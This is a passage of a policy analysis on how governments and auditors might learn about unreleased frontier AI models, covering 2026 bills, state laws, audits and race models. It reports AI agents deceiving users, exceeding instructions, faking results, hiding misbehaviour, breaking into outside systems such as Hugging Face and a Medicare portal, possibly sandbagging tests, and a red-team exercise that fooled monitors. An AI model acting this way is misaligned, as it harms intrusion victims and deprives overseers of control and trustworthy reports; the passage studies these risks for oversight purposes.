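Under Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could stop a company from using its own model if the Secretary found that developing, deploying or internally using it posed a present or impending catastrophic risk. The order could be narrow. For example, it might let Larkfield keep using Heron 2 to write code but forbid the twelve senior staff to use the version that never refuses.

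The process begins with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it as often as necessary but must make a new finding each time. A company could lose the use of its model for up to 135 days before the Secretary had to make a new finding to renew the final order.

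Under Obernolte's bill, such an order also covers modified versions of the model and any later model trained largely on its outputs, unless the order provides otherwise. Larkfield couldn't get around an order on Heron 2 by training a Heron 3 largely on Heron 2's outputs and switching to the new model. A successor that already existed when the order arrived would not be covered automatically, but the Secretary could add it by name.

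An emergency order would also reveal that the model existed, because it must identify the company and the model, and four congressional committees would receive a copy within three days. The public would learn of it when the Secretary published a final order, perhaps with redactions. Congress and the public might learn more about an unreleased model from an order than from years of quarterly summaries, although by then the government would already consider the model an emergency.

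The bill gives these powers to one official whom the President can dismiss, which is a weakness for the balance of power. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final one had replaced it. A President who wanted to favour one developer could have the Secretary suspend a rival's best model for six weeks on a preliminary determination. But the bill also limits the President, because no one in the federal government may restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk except through Section 8. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that the Trump administration was already preventing model releases on unspecified criteria.

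The group's own blueprint involves the courts much sooner. An emergency order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and the order would expire if the court didn't rule within a fixed period. This design seems safer for anyone who fears governments as well as companies. But officials would have only three days to assemble technical evidence about an unfamiliar model, which they could do only if they had been monitoring it beforehand.

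### Filings on automated research

The blueprint by Americans for Responsible Innovation treats a model as deployed once its developer uses it internally, so the blueprint's safety standards and government examinations would apply to Heron 2 from its first internal use. The blueprint has no revenue test, so it would cover even a company that sold nothing if that company had started training a model of at least 10^26 operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

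Automated AI research is the only one of the blueprint's five risk areas with its own reports. The group gives three reasons. First, faster research could speed up every other danger and move too quickly for the rules to keep up. Second, people see less of the research as they hand it over to AI, so reporting will be harder to set up later. Third, nobody knows whether AI systems that improve AI would cause runaway progress or stall, and the companies that hold the evidence that could settle this have an incentive to keep it private. The third reason should also appeal to sceptics of runaway progress, because the reports would support their view if they were right.

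The proposed reports are modeled on American stock market rules, which require listed companies to file quarterly accounts and announce important events within days. A developer would report the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work in each of four categories of research activity. The group prefers this measure to company estimates, such as the number of researchers that the AI replaces, because an auditor can check computing records. Companies could include such estimates only as a supplement.

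Each filing would also describe human oversight, including the share of the AI's work that a person has examined. The blueprint's test of whether oversight means anything covers four points:

- whether people can and do step in before the AI's work enters the wider research process;
- whether the amount and speed of that work leave them time to check it properly;
- whether they have the information and resources to verify that the system is safe;
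- whether the review process gives them real control over the AI's decisions.

Larkfield might do badly here. Its experts review 35 per cent of the changes to the training process. That could be adequate if they pick the risky ones and have a day for each, but it would be close to useless if they had two minutes per change.

The four-day rule is the blueprint's best feature. Suppose Heron 2 raised the share of Larkfield's research computing that runs without people from 20 to 60 per cent in a month. If that is a material change, the company would have to report it within four business days of discovering it. With quarterly filing alone, officials could remain unaware of it for almost three months. Four business days might span six calendar days. Even at the faster pace that Stix and colleagues consider, algorithms would become only about 4 per cent more efficient in that time.

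The rule depends on a good definition of a material change, and the blueprint leaves the details to later regulations. The rule also covers only changes in how the company does research, so it wouldn't require a filing if Heron 2 became much better at hacking but Larkfield's research went on as before. A separate part of the blueprint might require one, since each company's safety framework must state at what point the company will notify federal authorities about each kind of danger.

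Officials would learn about models' capabilities mainly by testing. Government examiners would check models against the danger thresholds in each company's framework, no matter who was using them. From the tests and filings together, the government would learn that Heron 2 exists, roughly how capable it is, and how much of Larkfield's research it does. This is the only federal proposal that would reliably give officials all three facts.

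The public would learn much less. It would see summaries of the filings on safety, evaluation and oversight, and an annual report combining information from all the companies. Test results would become public when a company released a model. Federal officials would therefore know more about unreleased models, while almost everyone else would know about as little as before. That might be enough to prevent accidents, but it would do little about Kokotajlo's scenario, in which the White House and the leading company keep a secret from Congress and the public.

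The group pressed the idea again in the autumn. On 26 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* on a framework from the group that would give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in developing new models. The timing was good because a federal task force under Jay Clayton was then working out how the government should deal with AI developers. A task force can recommend or request such reports, but companies could refuse unless a law required them.

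### Bills that start from release

On 24 September, Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford presented a bill with more familiar disclosure rules (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The AI Systems Transparency Act (WGMD, *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency*) would require companies to disclose what data their models collect, how they protect children and adults, and what they do to prevent misuse and dangerous operation. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, would enforce the rules.

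This bill would do little to reveal a hidden lead. As WGMD describes it, companies would update their disclosures when they release a new model or substantially change an existing one. Larkfield hasn't released Heron 2, and it would be hard to call a model with its own pretraining run a change to Heron 1. Even after a release, the listed subjects cover how a company treats its users, which would help a parent choosing a chatbot more than a government trying to work out which company is ahead.

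The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would subject advanced systems to evaluation. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported in mid-September that the two were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Evaluation can reveal far more than a company's own summary, but whether such a law covers internal models depends on how it defines "deploy." If it required an evaluation only before a model left the company, Larkfield could use Heron 2 internally for years without one. The law would even give Larkfield a small reason to keep the model internal, because releasing it would require an evaluation.

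The same question arises over a broader Senate draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on 14 September that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. A duty of care is a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against harming others, and it could in principle cover harm from internal use. A power to block releases would not stop Larkfield from running Heron 2 internally.

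Two days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the Senate's leaders about this gap. They asked for more examination of models before deployment, "both internally and externally", and for mandatory independent audits. They argued that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that voluntary promises cover only what the companies allow. Requiring checks before staff use a model would be stricter than anything in the FRONTIER Act, which lets a company start using a model and then report on the risks.

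### What would happen to the state laws

The federal proposals also differ on whether they would add to the state rules or replace them. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would prevent states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. Rep. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the section is aimed at, though a state might argue that obligations already in force aren't new.

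Replacing California's rules would probably be a net gain for anyone who wants to know about internal models, because the replacement defines incidents more widely and sets higher daily penalties. New York would lose more, because its new office could otherwise add its own reporting requirements. States might still be able to require some disclosures, because the section covers disclosures about a model's capabilities only where they relate to catastrophic risk. A state could perhaps require reports on automated AI research for the sake of competition or jobs, though companies would surely challenge this in court.

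The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan. Americans for Responsible Innovation instead proposes letting a company satisfy a state requirement by obeying a federal one that covers the same conduct and is at least as protective. States could require more, and the federal rules would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed them.

California's protection for employees who report dangers would probably survive the FRONTIER Act, because Section 9 covers what developers disclose and who audits them. A Larkfield safety researcher in San Francisco could still tell the state's attorney general about Heron 2 if it posed a catastrophic danger, even if California could no longer require the company to report on it.

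## Whether outsiders can check the reports

Under almost all of these rules, companies report on themselves, and most of the officials who read the reports have no way to test the models. A report can mislead because the company hides something, measures its model badly, or doesn't know what the model has done. Honesty prevents only the first of these problems, and an outsider needs different evidence to detect each of the three.

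### Hidden models and missing pages

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company with the unreleased model Heron 2, wanted to look weaker than it is. It could leave Heron 2 out of its reports or send officials the scores of an earlier version. An outsider with access to the company's own data might notice either.

METR had that kind of access to Anthropic in autumn 2026. Anthropic had set itself a warning threshold, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its August 2026 Risk Report, a public document on the dangers of its models, Anthropic said it had not reached that threshold. It invited METR to examine this claim, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI that builds better AI). METR spent about 11 weeks studying internal test scores and data on training, and interviewing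 staff.

The main finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The underlying estimate, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that scores on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The data included three unreleased models, code-named Models 2, 3 and 4, which Anthropic finished training in July, August–September and September–October respectively.

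Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at public models could have seen a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress. That account no longer fits when those three internal models are included. Unreleased models can therefore mislead outsiders about the trend as well as about who is strongest today, but outsiders with enough access can correct the mistake.

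But Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that about 80 per cent of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI, but most of the reasoning behind that number is missing from the public version. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details could help others go faster. The public therefore has METR's word in place of Anthropic's, which is an improvement because METR has less reason to slant the findings, but readers still can't reproduce them.

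METR also knew the three models by code names that Anthropic had given it. A reviewer who works from a company's own list will struggle to notice a missing model, though nothing suggests that Anthropic withheld a fourth.

Members of Congress have had far less access than METR. After the Hugging Face attack, Rep. Casar's office asked OpenAI for the logs of its agents' activity. OpenAI replied on 31 August by citing a conference presentation, a blog post and outside research, and Casar called the reply insufficient because it didn't include the logs. Senator Josh Hawley complained that OpenAI's report had "redacted many important details", according to Axios' *Scoop: OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate, and that as far as they knew, everyone who had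 examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They wanted a federal body that could compel documents and testimony.

### Measurements that don't hold up

A company can also publish everything it knows and still be wrong. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's previous Risk Report, from February. Anthropic had argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, citing a survey of staff who used Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and its argument overlooked that AI could speed up research a lot before it could do all of it.

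METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion. It relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and said that it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. A good outside review can catch honest mistakes like the miscounted answer, which an official who received only a summary of the survey could not have spotted.

The August report fared somewhat better. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. But they thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its warning threshold by then, and METR said the public report understated the acceleration overall. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and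 didn't see the unredacted version. She also notes that Anthropic said in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Investors can sue over a misleading filing of this kind, so it may be more reliable than a blog post.

The review was thorough but slow. The August report covered events up to 15 July, as Mowshowitz notes, and METR published its review on 5 November. During those 16 weeks Anthropic finished training Models 3 and 4. At twice the old pace, 16 weeks brings as much progress as more than seven months did before. Rivals and governments that waited for the independent review therefore got outdated information about the company.

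Even with good access, it can be unclear how to measure a model. Anthropic employees who used the strongest internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. The two figures measure different things, and staff may be poor judges of their own speed. A company that reported only the productivity figure would give outsiders a very inflated idea of its lead. Mowshowitz also quotes scores from the August report on how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers: 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview, 50.3 for the later Mythos 5 and 62.8 for Model 2. Either Mythos 5 was worse at this work than its predecessor or the test can't reliably detect differences of a few points.

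In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam doubts all tests of this kind. He argues that they favour tasks a computer can mark right or wrong, while real research is messier. He finds that OpenAI's data on its own use of AI show much slower growth than forecasts based on such tests. He used little data from Anthropic because it hadn't published anything as detailed. METR concedes that its estimate covers "well-specified tasks" and might overstate the acceleration in other work. The relevant abilities of public models are also becoming harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Stronger unreleased models will presumably be even harder to measure.

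### Things the company doesn't know

METR's broadest study of unreleased models took place in February and March 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used those models. To assess whether AI agents could cause serious harm inside the companies that run them, METR examined what the agents could do, whether they might try something harmful, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

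METR measured the agents' ability with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. The agents could complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. They were significantly worse at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary. METR judged their motives from incidents it collected from public documents, private reports by the companies and its own tests. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

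METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

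If a rogue deployment occurred, even an honest company's reports would leave it out. The study is therefore good evidence about a danger that self-reporting can miss. It provides less evidence about the balance of power, because its main conclusions concern control of the agents, not which company was ahead.

METR wrote a private report for each company. The company could then decide which of its non-public evidence METR was allowed to publish, but it had no editorial control over METR's conclusions. METR prefers repeating such a study periodically to assessing a single model when it is publicly released, which seems right for models that may never be released.

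Companies learn what their agents have done mainly through monitoring, so outsiders have also tested the monitors. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes. Monitors can often read the reasoning of current models, so METR thought these models would find the same tricks very hard. METR's *Updates* lists a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, published in October, which also found new vulnerabilities. That month METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour.

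A report can be wrong without deliberate deception. Anthropic disclosed in August that one of its classifiers, programs that screen a model's conversations for dangerous content, had a gap that the company had not noticed for eleven months. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) links this gap to a retrospective change in Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risk. Any earlier report that described the classifier as working would have been wrong without Anthropic knowing it.

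### How late the news came in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 show how long outsiders may wait to learn what happened. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the entry. The company took at least 44 days to find out and at least ten more to tell the government.

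New York's 72-hour deadline, the EU code's five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach and California's 15-day deadline all start at about the time a company learns of an incident. Where they applied, the two shorter deadlines would have reduced the second delay, which came after the company learned of the incident. None of the three would have reduced the first delay, before the company learned of it, which was probably longer. To shorten that delay, a company has to monitor its agents better or let someone else monitor them.

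Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached outside organisations in incidents dating back to April, so the public learned of the earliest at least three months after it happened. News of the Hugging Face attack came much faster, but it came from the victim, which announced on 16 July that an outside party had got into its systems, according to the Office of Rep. Casar. Victims that detect break-ins are a useful check on developers, though they may not know whose model was responsible. This check is missing when a model only speeds up its owner's research, because there is no victim to report it.

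METR's later search of the records of OpenAI's agents found only three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human to the hacking, Platformer reports. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI to study the attack. Their visit produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a detailed account that mainly covers the week from 7 to 13 July. Investigating other incidents might take much longer. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked when OpenAI had learned that its agents might have used other websites to coordinate, and why it hadn't disclosed this.

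The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases of agents that defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to log all such incidents and investigate the worst ones thoroughly, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the investigations. The investigators would need to run the models involved and study their training data. A company's written summary can't replace that, because the same model may behave quite differently on the next run.

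### What an audit could confirm

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that publishing more information isn't enough, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and most readers couldn't interpret them. They want independent auditors to examine the confidential material and publish conclusions that others can rely on. The audits would cover the whole company, including models that only its staff use.

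Audits vary widely in how much they prove, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company. At AAL-3, the auditor would take still less for granted. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies, and say the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

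The level needed to confirm a claim about an unreleased model depends heavily on the claim. The definitions suggest the following for Larkfield.

| Larkfield's claim | What the auditor would need | Lowest level that seems sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Heron 2 can score at least 88 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro | The model, to run the test again | AAL-1 |
| 64 per cent of the company's AI use runs on internally deployed models | Computing records and interviews with staff | AAL-2, if the records are genuine |
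| Larkfield has no model stronger than Heron 2 | A complete record of what it has trained, and proof that nobody has hidden anything | AAL-4 |

A company with a secret lead has a motive to understate its model's abilities, and it is much harder to verify that a model lacks an ability than that it has one. If Heron 2 passes a test in front of the auditor, it can do at least that much. If it fails, Larkfield may have supplied a weaker copy or set the model up badly, or the model may have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. The claim in the last row matters most for the balance of power, and nobody can yet fully confirm it.

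An auditor at AAL-2 could still make that lie hard to maintain. Suppose each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. A training run of 10^26 operations then takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 50,000 chips for 58 days. Larkfield would have to explain what those chips had been doing to anyone who added up its computing records. A shorter run that made an existing model much better would be easier to hide, and more efficient algorithms would make hiding it easier still.

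Brundage and colleagues think an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, so each conclusion should list its assumptions and lapse when one of them stops being true. A new release or a serious incident should trigger a fresh review. They also suggest sending the full report to the company's board, and sometimes to regulators, while the public gets a redacted version. METR's report on Anthropic was about 100 pages long before redaction. If a regulator had the right to read all of it, Anthropic could keep its methods from competitors and the government could still check METR's reasoning.

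### Auditors with a legal right and guests

Of the three state laws, only Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits, which must take place every year from 2028. The auditors' presence would then not depend on the company's goodwill. But an annual auditor might first hear of an internal model after staff had already replaced it. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026. The proposed FRONTIER Act would have licensed assessors report at least twice a year.

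Two California bills deal with the supply and quality of auditors. SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside bodies that would check AI developers' safety measures. CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* reported on the bill's progress in 2026. AB 1405, as introduced, would have AI auditors register with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct. Rules like these could help the public tell a serious audit from a favourable one, but they would provide information about unreleased models only if the audits had to cover those models.

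In September 2026, Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside the leading developers and committed Anthropic to this. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff members "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. An evaluator in the building every week could learn of a new model when staff start using it, long before an annual audit or even a quarterly summary.

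However, the companies can withdraw this access, and its value depends on what evaluators are allowed to tell outsiders. The earlier terms varied a lot. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review entirely. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers expected later work to have different terms. If an embedded evaluator found that a company was months ahead of its rivals but could publish this only with the company's permission, the finding would do very little for the balance of power.

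METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Critics worry more about its dependence on the companies' cooperation, since an evaluator that annoys a company may lose access. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms that would stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. They also want a body with the power to discipline auditors, like the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies.

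Employees can catch some lies that invited outsiders would miss. A Larkfield engineer who uses Heron 2 every day knows that it exists, whatever the company has told its auditor, and could expose a false summary with one message. California's SB 53 protects only some of the employees who might send such a message. Whistleblowers also can't reveal what nobody at the company has noticed, and without documents they may have only an opinion to offer. Hawley cited three Anthropic researchers who had publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Such a warning may be sincere and well informed, but a rival or a government can't use it to work out how strong an unreleased model is.

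This protection could also weaken as the models improve. If Larkfield limited its best model to the twelve senior staff who can use the version that never refuses, only those twelve would be potential whistleblowers with direct knowledge of the model.

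## What disclosure may cost: racing, theft and lost trade secrets

The easier a report is to check, the more useful it is to rivals and spies, because they can rely on it too. People who think disclosure does more harm than good expect rivals to respond by cutting corners on safety, and thieves and imitators to use the reports to catch up. Whether rivals would cut corners depends partly on how close the race is, how hostile they are to each other, and how much luck decides who wins.

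### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster for everyone.

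A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, the enmity between the teams, runs from 0 to 1. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe and successful AI as bad as a disaster, so it will take almost any risk to avoid losing.

Suppose two teams with that much enmity have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.3, out of a maximum of 2. If each knows only its own capability, each team's safety level is half its capability under the formulas. The stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 20 per cent.

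Now suppose each team can also see the other's capability. If the leader kept its safety at 0.8, its score would be 0.8, and the follower could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.5. The follower would prefer a roughly even chance of disaster to certain defeat. The leader expects this and cuts its safety too. The same reasoning repeats until the leader's safety is down to 0.3. At that point, the follower could only tie by giving up all safety, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent.

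When one team is far ahead, knowing both teams' capabilities reduces the risk of disaster. If the capabilities were 1.9 and 0.4 and both teams knew it, the leader could be perfectly safe and still win. If the leader knew only its own capability, it would accept a 5 per cent chance of disaster to guard against a rival that might be close behind.

The table shows the average chance of disaster over all possible pairs of capabilities, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

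| Two teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity (*e* = 1), µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half enmity (*e* = 0.5), µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest, because a team that doesn't know its own strength gains too little from cutting corners. But AI companies in 2026 test their own models constantly, so a disclosure law would move them from knowing only their own capabilities (the third column) to knowing their rivals' as well (the fourth). That raises the danger in the first row but lowers it in the second, where there is less enmity and a smaller range of capabilities, which makes cutting corners a more effective way to win. Armstrong and colleagues note this exception in their analysis, though in their abstract they write only that more information means more danger.

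### When luck decides part of the race

In Armstrong's model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the model but add luck. Their competitors are two states, and if the states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

exp(*m* *k*₁) / [exp(*m* *k*₁) + exp(*m* *k*₂)].

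The number *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race, or how reliably a small lead brings victory. A state ahead by 0.3 wins 57 per cent of the time when *m* is 1, 86 per cent when it is 6 and 95 per cent when it is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the effect of luck disappears and the model approaches Armstrong's.

In the main simulation, with enmity at 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public information is more dangerous than private information only when *m* is above 6. Below that, it makes the race safer. When luck matters more, giving up some safety raises the chance of winning by less, and two states that know they are close in strength both quickly become more careful. States that know only their own strength adjust more slowly, so the weaker ones keep taking risks.

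Even in very decisive races, disclosure may do little harm. With the same enmity, maximum capability and no luck, Armstrong's formulas give a 49 per cent chance of disaster whether information is public or private.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be more decisive in their final stages, or when a technology improves on an existing one, than early on. AI development has features of both. Each new model builds on the last, which suggests a decisive race, but if Pachocki is right that the field has overlooked simple ideas, luck may determine who finds them first. Companies that think progress is fast and certain will act as though the race is decisive, so hype could make disclosure more dangerous.

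Some of Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical cases also suggest that a report does more good if others can verify it. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States couldn't check this, believed it was far behind, and rapidly built long-range missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Believable evidence of the real number might have prevented much of this race. But a public demonstration can also start a race. President Eisenhower had given his satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and the first American satellite followed four months later. By contrast, South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to build any. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it.

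Both models also assume a race with one winner and a very large prize, which leaves out much of what matters for a balance of power. If many parties had similar AI systems, companies would lose much less by coming second and have less reason to cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly argue that even bitter rivals are unlikely to take big risks to build the next generation of fighter jets first, because losing that race changes little.

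This also implies that disclosure reduces the chance of an accident partly by persuading the weaker side in these races to compete less, which leaves the leader with less opposition. Someone who supports disclosure to prevent accidents might welcome that, but it is a problem for anyone who wants a balance of power.

Neither model includes a regulator who could punish a company for cutting corners, or an agreement between competitors. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of such races, gives some grounds for optimism. It finds that when rivals are moderately hostile, the one behind won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the weaker side gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Rivals would struggle to agree on such a pact without knowing roughly who was ahead. Armstrong and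 colleagues also warn that secrecy can prevent the trust that agreements need.

### Whether announcements speed up rivals

The events of 2026 provide little direct evidence that announcing a capability speeds up rivals. Anthropic's Claude Mythos alarmed banks in particular because it could apparently find and exploit weaknesses in almost any website or browser. OpenAI presented GPT-5.4-Cyber in mid-April, soon after Anthropic unveiled Mythos. Semafor's *OpenAI unveils a rival to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) describes it as a rival model, also with restricted access. OpenAI may have launched it earlier because of Mythos. But it could hardly have developed such a model from scratch so quickly, and an Anthropic co-founder had warned that other powerful hacking models were coming soon anyway.

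By June OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Claude Mythos rival GPT-5.6 Sol under government access* reports OpenAI's claim that the model matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting real security flaws, while producing about a third as much text. Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 was still ahead. This doesn't show that Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview made OpenAI work faster. To tell, one would need to know OpenAI's schedule before the announcement and whether it shortened its safety tests afterwards.

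The Navier–Stokes rumours are better evidence of cause and effect, but they changed only what OpenAI's agents worked on, and only for a few days. They don't show that OpenAI trained its next model faster or took less care over it.

Rivals can also copy one another's precautions, as OpenAI did when it matched Anthropic's pledge to host outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues expect disclosure to encourage this, because companies like to be seen as the best in their industry. But they also worry that a company that learns its competitors have weaker rules may use that to justify not improving its own.

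### Existence, ability and method

A rival or a foreign intelligence service could learn from a report that a model exists, what it can do, and how the company made it.

News that a model exists is probably worth the least. If a rival heard only that Larkfield, the invented company from earlier, had finished Heron 2, it would know a new generation was coming and might change its own launch plans. Charnock and colleagues count early knowledge of a new pretraining run as sensitive business information for this reason. A thief would also know there was something new to steal. A government with satellites may already know about the model, since the data centres and power supplies needed for a large training run are visible from outside. Smaller rivals without satellites would learn more from the disclosure.

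Knowing what the model can do is more valuable. If a report showed how far Heron 2 outperforms the public Heron 1 in simulated network attacks, a foreign service would know that Heron 2 was worth much more effort to steal. Rivals would also learn that such an improvement was possible.

But keeping a model's capabilities secret also makes the model harder to protect. Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders find it especially hard to judge the strongest unreleased models, and therefore how much damage could follow if an adversary stole one. A government that didn't know about Heron 2's hacking ability might not realise how well Larkfield needed to guard it, so disclosing that ability could help prevent a theft even though it could also motivate one.

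The method is the most valuable of the three. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. Stix and colleagues have algorithmic efficiency tripling each year. At that rate, saving a year or two in AI would cut the computing power needed for the same result to between a third and a ninth.

Judging who is ahead doesn't require knowing how they got there. A report could state Heron 2's test scores without describing its training data or architecture. But some proposed and existing disclosures come close to revealing methods. Charnock and colleagues want companies to say what kinds of work their internal models do, which could reveal how they organise research or suggest uses that rivals hadn't thought of. The EU's Model Report must mention new discoveries that change the assessment of risk, and those discoveries could interest an imitator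 more than anything else in the report.

A thief who gets a model's weights has the finished model and doesn't need to know how to train it. None of these reports contains weights, but a careless one could make the weights easier to steal by describing the company's security measures. Charnock and colleagues think companies can usually publish the training methods that shape a model's behaviour without exposing a specific weakness, but that exact details of safeguards, such as monitoring for misuse, should go only to trusted outsiders.

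### When inspections reveal too much

Governments have faced a similar problem when trying to limit weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Suppose inspections must catch at least 60 per cent of violations to deter cheating, but inspections that catch more than 50 per cent would also show the inspecting country where to attack. No agreement is then possible, even though both countries would be better off with one. In their model, two countries could always reach an agreement if inspections exposed nothing the inspecting country could exploit, however tempting it was to cheat.

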